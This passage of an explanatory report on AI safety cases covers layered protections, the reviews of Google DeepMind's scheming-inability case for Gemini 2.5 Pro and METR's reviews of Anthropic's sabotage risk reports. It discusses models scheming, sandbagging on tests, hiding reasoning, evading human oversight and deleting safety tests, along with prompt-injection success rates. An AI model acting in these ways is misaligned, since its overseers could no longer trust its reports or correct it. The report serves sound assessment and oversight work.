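Improving the protections separately would hardly help. If the maker halved each one's failure rate to 5% without fixing the library, the true figure would still be about 2%, although the calculation that assumes independence would give about 0.01%. Adding a fourth protection that fails independently 10% of the time would reduce the true figure to about 0.2%.

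The maker can look for shared faults by testing the protections together. The rule that Clymer and colleagues give for combining probabilities is

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

Here P(A | B) is the probability of A if B has happened. In practice, the maker should test the second protection on the attacks that got past the first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the filter, 40 of those 100 also get past the checker, and 20 of those 40 also get past the monitor. The combined failure rate is 2%. If the maker had tested each protection on a separate set of attacks, it could have found three failure rates of 10% and no sign of the shared fault. Even the 2% applies only to attacks like those in the test, since a real attacker who discovered the encoding would use it every time.

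### What a combined score leaves out

Managers who approve many AI systems may want a single score for each. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose calculating this score continuously from test results. A company divides a claim into objectives and risks, links each risk to tests, and gives every part a weight and a minimum score. Software then combines the results into weighted averages, ending with one score for the whole claim.

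Their worked example is a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work:

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 60% | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Resistance to manipulation | 40% | 77% | 80% | Fail |
| Whole claim | | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

Resistance to manipulation failed mainly because an automated attacker succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to inject instructions. That test counts for one fifth of the total score. If every data protection test had scored 100%, the attacker could have succeeded in 84% of its attempts and the total would still have reached 80%. Averaging makes sense only if a good result on one test makes up for a bad result on another, but keeping complete logs, one of the data protection tests, doesn't stop an attack.

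Lupo and colleagues recognise that an average can hide failures. Their method therefore checks each part against its own minimum, records any failure as an exception and requires the company to fix it. A manager who reads the exceptions will learn about the attacks. But Lupo and colleagues also propose combining the results for many systems into one score for the whole organisation, and a manager who sees only that score may never read the exceptions.

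Exceptions also can't reveal a risk that nobody has tested, because only tested risks enter the calculation. Suppose the coding agent scores 99%, 97% and 95% on its three covered pathways. With equal weights, the total is 97%. The other five pathways don't affect the total, so it would be the same if the agent put a security flaw in every program it wrote. Counting those five as zero would give 36%, which is also misleading, since an untested pathway may be harmless. Reporting the three scores separately and adding "five of eight pathways not covered" would be more informative.

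Lupo and colleagues rated existing assurance frameworks on governance, operations and audit, and did not let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This stricter rule would suit a release decision better than an average. A risk class that misses its minimum would block the release until someone reduces the risk or explicitly accepts it. The weighted score would still be useful for noticing that a system has become worse since last month.

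### How broad a safety case should be

Researchers disagree about whether every safety case should cover as much as possible. A developer might conclude that it should, because an unassessed risk could undermine the whole decision.

Clymer and colleagues limit their safety cases to catastrophes, suggesting a scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They focus on decisions to deploy a system, including within the company, but say the framework could be adapted to training decisions.

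Feakins and colleagues object to limiting a safety case to catastrophic harm and to deployment. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who would decide that. They also point out that a sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. They argue that a case limited to deployment relies too much on tests of the finished model.

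The proposed procedure is the one engineers use in other safety-critical industries. The developer identifies hazards before and during development, removes those it can, and reduces the rest. It records the remaining risks in a log, and a named person accepts them or pays for more work. For each hazard, the safety case then gives separate arguments about development, deployment and the time after release. To reduce the risk of weapons advice, for instance, the developer would consider what is in the training data before relying on the finished model to refuse.

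The paper's example covers time more broadly than it covers harm. Its main goal is that the system has no catastrophic impact, and it covers only two hazards: weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. The paper presents these as two of many possible hazards, so the example doesn't contradict its argument, but it doesn't show that anyone can complete a case that also covers ordinary harms.

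Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, go further. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the developer weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that the case connects technical claims to the people and organisations using the system, and "grounded" means that it follows established safety practice. The full case consists of four linked arguments:

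- **Ethics:** whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed among the people affected.
- **System:** whether the whole system is safe in its setting, including its human operators.
- **Purpose-specific model:** whether a model trained for one task has suitable data and meets its safety requirements.
- **General-purpose model:** whether a model's broad capabilities could cause unacceptable outcomes. The work of Clymer and colleagues belongs here.

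Two of their medical examples show what the extra breadth can add. In the first, researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while doctors treating the same patients made them in 3%. After the researchers changed the model's training to discourage them, its rate fell to 8%. They knew what to change because they had started from a clinical hazard and traced it back to the model.

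In the second example, intensive care nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug. But in an emergency, a doctor may order the drug verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment even while working as designed. Watching the nurses work could reveal this problem, which testing the model would probably miss.

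Ibrahim Habli is an author of both critiques, so they are not fully independent. The examples are persuasive for hospitals, where the developer knows who will use the system and for what. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, and could never write a system argument for every hospital, bank and school that might use it.

Supporters of narrow cases have practical reasons. In 2024, AISI planned to work on sketches that focused on loss of control and autonomy. It thought full cases for much more advanced models were impossible at the time, and expected a detailed sketch of one part to be easier to check for holes than a high-level argument. A broad case that nobody can finish gives a decision-maker little to rely on. Habli and colleagues concede that narrowly focused studies can offer stronger and more detailed evidence.

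The other reason is severity. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for more severe harms, following a table used in aviation that combines likelihood with severity. They think the limit for AI permanently taking power from humanity should be far lower than for an accident that kills 10 to 100 people. Showing that a risk is below a very low limit takes a lot of evidence, so it is reasonable to work on the most severe harms first.

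The severity of a catastrophic risk doesn't justify ignoring less severe ones. A 0.1% chance of an event that kills 5,000 people means five expected deaths. A medical tool that causes one death in each of 200 hospitals would kill 40 times as many. The catastrophe may still deserve priority, especially if society could not recover from it, but the tool's use in hospitals also needs a safety case.

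The disagreement is smaller than it appears. AISI wanted to combine detailed sketches with more general templates, and Habli and colleagues call the work on frontier safety cases "significant and essential". In the most practical arrangement, developers write narrow cases, and whoever makes the release decision keeps a broad list of risks that shows which cases are missing. A hospital could include the developer's claim about weapons in its own case and add evidence about its nurses and patients. When a company releases a model directly to the public, no organization in between does this, so the company has to keep the list and take responsibility for the gaps itself.

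### Deciding whether to use the coding agent

A customer's head of engineering can now combine the claims. Suppose the firm will accept at most a 5% chance of a serious incident over the six months the claim covers, and wants to give the agent 1,000 tasks a week.

Only one pathway, mistakes in production, has a usable rate. Over six months, the claim allows an average of up to about 0.5 mistaken changes to a live system. If the firm estimates that one in 20 such changes would do serious harm, the risk is up to about 2.6%. The firm's limit is 5%, which leaves 2.4% for the other seven pathways, and it has no rate for any of them. For the two pathways that hired attackers tested, the maker can report only how long the attackers tried. The firm therefore can't show that it meets its limit.

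It can still reduce the damage that an incident could do:

| Pathway | What the firm has | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in production | About 2.6% over six months | Keep the agent away from live systems |
| Injected instructions; borrowed passwords | 20 days of attacks without success on the current checker | Use projects with no user data or stored passwords |
| Deleted safety tests | No claim | Have a second engineer approve every deletion |
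| Malicious request | The supplier's claim, if it applies to coding agents | Check the supplier's conditions; limit which staff can use the agent |
| Insecure code | No assessment | Use the agent only for programs that outsiders can't reach |
| Unintended goal | No assessment | Compare the agent's reports with the test results |
| Fading attention | No assessment | Plant flaws every month and count how many the engineers catch |

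These restrictions make the agent less useful, because it can't work on the firm's main product, and a second approval takes time. An attacker might also still steal the source code of an internal program, so the firm should start with programs whose code it could lose without serious harm.

On this evidence, the head of engineering could reasonably approve the agent for a tool that books meeting rooms and refuse it for the payment system. To approve it for the payment system, the firm would need an assessment of the code the agent writes, a lower bound on production mistakes, and a test of the agent alongside any other agents that share its files.

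## Reviewing the scope of someone else's safety case

The head of engineering who approved the coding agent for a room-booking tool had to rely on other people's claims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for having outsiders check such claims. Authors tend to look for evidence that they are right, and a developer has a stake in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of review on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published.

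### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its top claim is that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", where X is mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Y is use inside the company. This is an inability argument, so Google DeepMind didn't have to show that the model's aims were good.

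As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both branches are true. For the first branch, Google DeepMind cited earlier research and its own threat modelling. It also reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. For the second branch, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and poorly on the awareness tests.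 Google DeepMind concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the same of the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases in the claims-arguments-evidence notation. It is meant to reach a conclusion that no remaining credible doubt could overturn. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, so the review isn't a neutral test of it, but most of the findings on scope would be just as convincing without the method.

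The team worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases and the method.
2. Each person read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They checked its purpose, its scope and the logic of the argument.
4. They drew their own model of the system.
5. They listed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the evidence and searched for counter-examples.
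7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach Nancy Leveson recommends. This offsets the authors' bias, but it will produce a long list of faults for almost any safety case. Readers should therefore pay more attention to which faults could change the decision than to how many there are.

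Many of the problems were already evident in the second step. The reviewers note that if they had been working closely with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing. But they had little contact with the company, which clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the paper. So anything the reviewers report as missing is missing from what Google DeepMind published, and the company may have it internally.

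### What the claim covered

Taken literally, the top claim covers every kind of severe harm, but the argument for it is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But they couldn't tell whether the case covered mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Google DeepMind lists mistakes as a separate class when it divides risks by cause.

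The case does not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written in an earlier paper that society should decide which harms count as severe. That may be right politically, but it left the reviewers to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The published case also lacks a model of the system. It doesn't specify whether "AI model" means the language model alone or includes its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers' own system model had eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and approve results, but Google DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. The other components matter because they can provide abilities the language model lacks. For example, a language model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions, or collect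 it in memory over several weeks.

"Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The paper doesn't identify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee them. A model that drafts research notes could do far less damage than one that changes the software on billions of phones.

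Finally, Google DeepMind didn't tie the four-month period to anything measurable. Its safety case depended on the model's inability to plan and understand its situation well, but its engineers would spend those months trying to improve both skills because they make a product more useful.

The reviewers noticed another problem on their first reading but didn't pursue it. Google DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but its first branch depends on human oversight. If managers stop checking the model's work closely, the model needs less stealth to cause harm, and the claim could become false even if the model doesn't change. The level of oversight should therefore have been one of the claim's conditions.

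### Two accidents as counter-examples

The first branch rests partly on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases in which they had, and chose two:

- **CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024.** The security company sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.
- **Knight Capital, August 1, 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

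Neither accident required any stealth. In both, people had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it was not severe. For CrowdStrike, they report losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the estimate they cite, "up to £2.3bn", is a maximum. Worldwide losses probably exceeded $1 billion, so CrowdStrike is the better example.

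The accident refutes the premise as worded, because people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm. It also counts against the broad top claim, which includes accidental harm. But a defender could narrow the premise to people who *intend* harm, which an accident doesn't directly refute. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost it billions of euros. That case is closer to scheming, but the trader used stealth, so it shows only that the stealth needed may be less than top human level.

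The accidents still weaken the narrower premise. Reviewers who approve a disastrous change made by mistake may also approve the same change made on purpose. A misaligned model might then need only enough stealth to make one harmful change look like an honest mistake.

These examples show that such harm is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. Software companies make enormous numbers of changes, and very few of them cause a disaster. But even a very low rate may be too high for a model that makes many changes. If one change in ten million causes severe harm, a model that makes a million changes a year has about a 10% chance of causing severe harm each year.

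### The verdict on the evidence

The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been too subjective.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth in Google DeepMind's tests | Moderate | The model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
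| Situational awareness | The model doesn't reliably show the particular behaviours tested | Moderate | The model lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The ratings were weak partly because there were fewer distinct tests than there seemed to be. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose each distinct test has a 50% chance of missing a model that has the ability. Eleven independent tests would all miss it only 0.05% of the time, but three would all miss it 12.5% of the time. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really informative.

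The model could also have done badly on purpose. Google DeepMind acknowledged this limitation but did nothing in the tests to rule it out, so it is unknown how well the tests would detect a model that deliberately did badly.

The first branch relies on human oversight, which had even less support. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is evidence against human oversight being effective. AI systems also work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check.

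Some of the criticism, such as the point that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, would apply to any safety case that relies on testing a model's behaviour. It doesn't help anyone decide whether this case is better or worse than another company's. But it does support their third counter-case, which calls for evidence about the company as well as the model, such as how the company controls updates and who can stop a release.

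### Google DeepMind's side

The review was possible only because Google DeepMind published its argument and released its tests. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They list 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already identified, including the possibility that companies would save money by supervising AI less closely than they supervise employees. Critics would have had much less to examine if Google DeepMind had published only "we tested for scheming and found no concerns."

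The best defence of the safety case is that Google DeepMind may never have meant it to support a release. The company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but its safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is strict for a research paper. They also acknowledge that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the whole field.

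This defence explains why the case is incomplete, but leaves the case's purpose unclear. Readers of a model card that cites a safety case could reasonably assume the case helped justify the release. Google DeepMind could have prevented this with one sentence about how it had used the case.

A safety case can name a defeater without resolving it. Google DeepMind called the defeaters in its own case important but expected the case to hold anyway. It didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

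### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more access. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own policy. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day as the report. It published its second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the following March.

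| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one interview with an employee | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| What METR agreed with | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is low | The risk is very low but not negligible |
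| Main doubts | Whether the model could hide simple misaligned reasoning; whether it recognised tests | Whether the alignment assessment would detect misalignment; little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities |
| Outside the scope | Harms other than sabotage, such as political bias and help with biological weapons | Harms other than sabotage |

Access allowed METR to correct claims that no outsider could have checked. In 2025 it asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

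METR also examined how Anthropic arrived at a survey result in the 2026 report. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

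METR found a gap in the scope too. The 2025 report had assumed that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. If one did and had weaker safeguards, the model would have more opportunities for sabotage there. The 2026 report omitted this assumption, and METR wanted it restored. The 2026 report also listed eight risk pathways instead of nine, leaving out leaks meant to sabotage the developer. Comparing a safety case with its previous version is a quick way to find changes like these.

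In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Judging the conclusion and the evidence separately is useful because a company may be right about today's model but rely on an argument that would not reveal a problem with the next one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its conclusion applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not to Claude Mythos Preview.

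METR got access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the entire March review. METR reports that it only had to rephrase one minor point, and it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. With a veto, the public might see only the reviews a company is willing to allow. Anthropic let METR disclose from the start that it was doing this review, so people could have noticed if it was never published.

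Developers sometimes find scope errors themselves. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. It also revised two passages that had seemed to cover all future alignment risks, limiting them to failures like those it had found in this model.

Readers without METR's access have to assume that Anthropic hasn't left out anything important. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's August report moderately reassuring, provided that assumption holds. The report is 186 pages long, so few customers will review it themselves.

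### What legal and voluntary audits cover

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California and New York don't require this. The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it also requires these developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk that includes risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal use of their models.

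The auditor checks the developer's compliance, which is a narrower task than judging whether the model is safe. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any deviations, and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit similarly, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations", which on its own might suggest that they judge the model itself, but the other summaries support the narrower reading.

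A developer can comply fully with a safety framework that does little to reduce risk. Suppose its framework requires a test for help with biological weapons every six months. The developer runs the test on time and records the results, so it complies. If the test would detect only 5% of dangerous models, the public is hardly any safer. The best framework that Stelling and colleagues scored got only 34%, so a company could comply fully with a framework that leaves out most of what they looked for. A company that fails an audit against a stricter framework might still be safer than one that passes against a weaker framework.

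A compliance audit is still useful because it can reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored its own threshold, which outsiders could rarely find out otherwise. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The voluntary White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. If the auditor finds that a company's controls work, that finding will support a claim about how the company is run, but a claim about what a particular model will do needs separate evidence.

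### Whether audits give false comfort

Some critics think audits could make things worse. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* responds to a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, under which the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits.

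Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies lost customers immediately if they were too strict, while any penalty for being too generous might come years later. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete in the same way, by being fast and cheap and asking for no more than the government's minimum. He adds that some buyers of AI would be happy with a lenient auditor, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

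According to Scholl, Freedman argues that independent organisations could keep the technical facts separate from politics. An organisation that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence, and competition would encourage better ways of measuring safety. Scholl doubts that the penalties would be large or prompt enough. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000.

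The Illinois law addresses part of this worry. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to the unredacted material it reasonably needs. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and could hire a more lenient one the following year. The government could prevent this by assigning auditors at random. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve safety measurement in Fathom's scheme. Losing that competition would matter less in Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises.

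METR's work is the best evidence that outside scrutiny can do more than provide false comfort. Without it, Anthropic might have published its mistaken belief about the pressure on the model's chain of thought. But readers who see only the words "independently audited" won't learn about the disagreements METR reported in detail. An audit summary would mislead fewer people if it began by stating the audit's scope, for example: "We checked whether the company followed its own framework. We did not assess whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe."

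### A checklist for reviewers

The order below puts the cheapest checks first. The examples come from a review of the finished claim for the coding agent.

1. **Ask which decision the case supports.** A case that informs research can have gaps that would be unacceptable in a case for release. The coding agent's claim is meant to help a firm decide whether to use the agent, so the reviewer should apply the stricter standard.

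2. **List the risk pathways before reading the developer's list.** Each reviewer should do this alone, then compare the lists. For the coding agent, a reviewer who remembered CrowdStrike might ask what happens if a customer's system automatically releases every approved merge. The agent could write a faulty setting, the engineer could approve it, and the live service could go down. The agent never runs a forbidden command, so the permission checker can't help. None of the maker's eight pathways covers this.

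3. **Compare the top claim with the argument, the evidence and any earlier version.** If they differ in scope, treat only the part they share as supported. The coding agent's claim gives a rate at which tasks "will change a live system by mistake", but the evidence concerns only commands. The maker should narrow the wording, or require customers not to release merges automatically.

4. **Look for missing limits.** The ten entries of the claim template are a convenient list. If a term such as "severe harm" has no definition, ask for one, or choose one and report that choice.

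5. **Draw the system and mark what the tests examined.** The claim for the coding agent covers jobs of up to four hours. If all 10,000 test tasks took less than an hour, the maker has no evidence about longer ones.

6. **Ask what would end the claim.** Check whether the developer is working to improve any ability that the claim assumes is absent, and whether anyone would notice if oversight became weaker. If important information is still missing at this point, request it before spending months on the evidence.

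7. **Test the premises with counter-examples.** For each one, write down which version of the premise it refutes.

8. **Check the sensitivity of the tests, count the distinct ones and redo the arithmetic.** The maker of the coding agent calculated one mistaken change per 50,000 tasks from 20 dangerous commands in 10,000 tasks. But 20 is also a sample. The true average could be as high as about 29 with 95% confidence, and the limit would then be one change per 34,000 tasks. A customer with 1,000 tasks a week should allow for up to about 1.5 such changes a year instead of one.

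9. **Go through the open defeaters.** For each, the developer should have resolved the doubt, or estimated the remaining risk and named the person who accepts it.

10. **Judge the conclusion and the argument separately.** The reviewer might agree that the coding agent is safe enough for a room-booking tool and still find that the maker hasn't shown it. The report should also disclose what access the reviewer had, who paid, who could block publication, and which risks the review left out.
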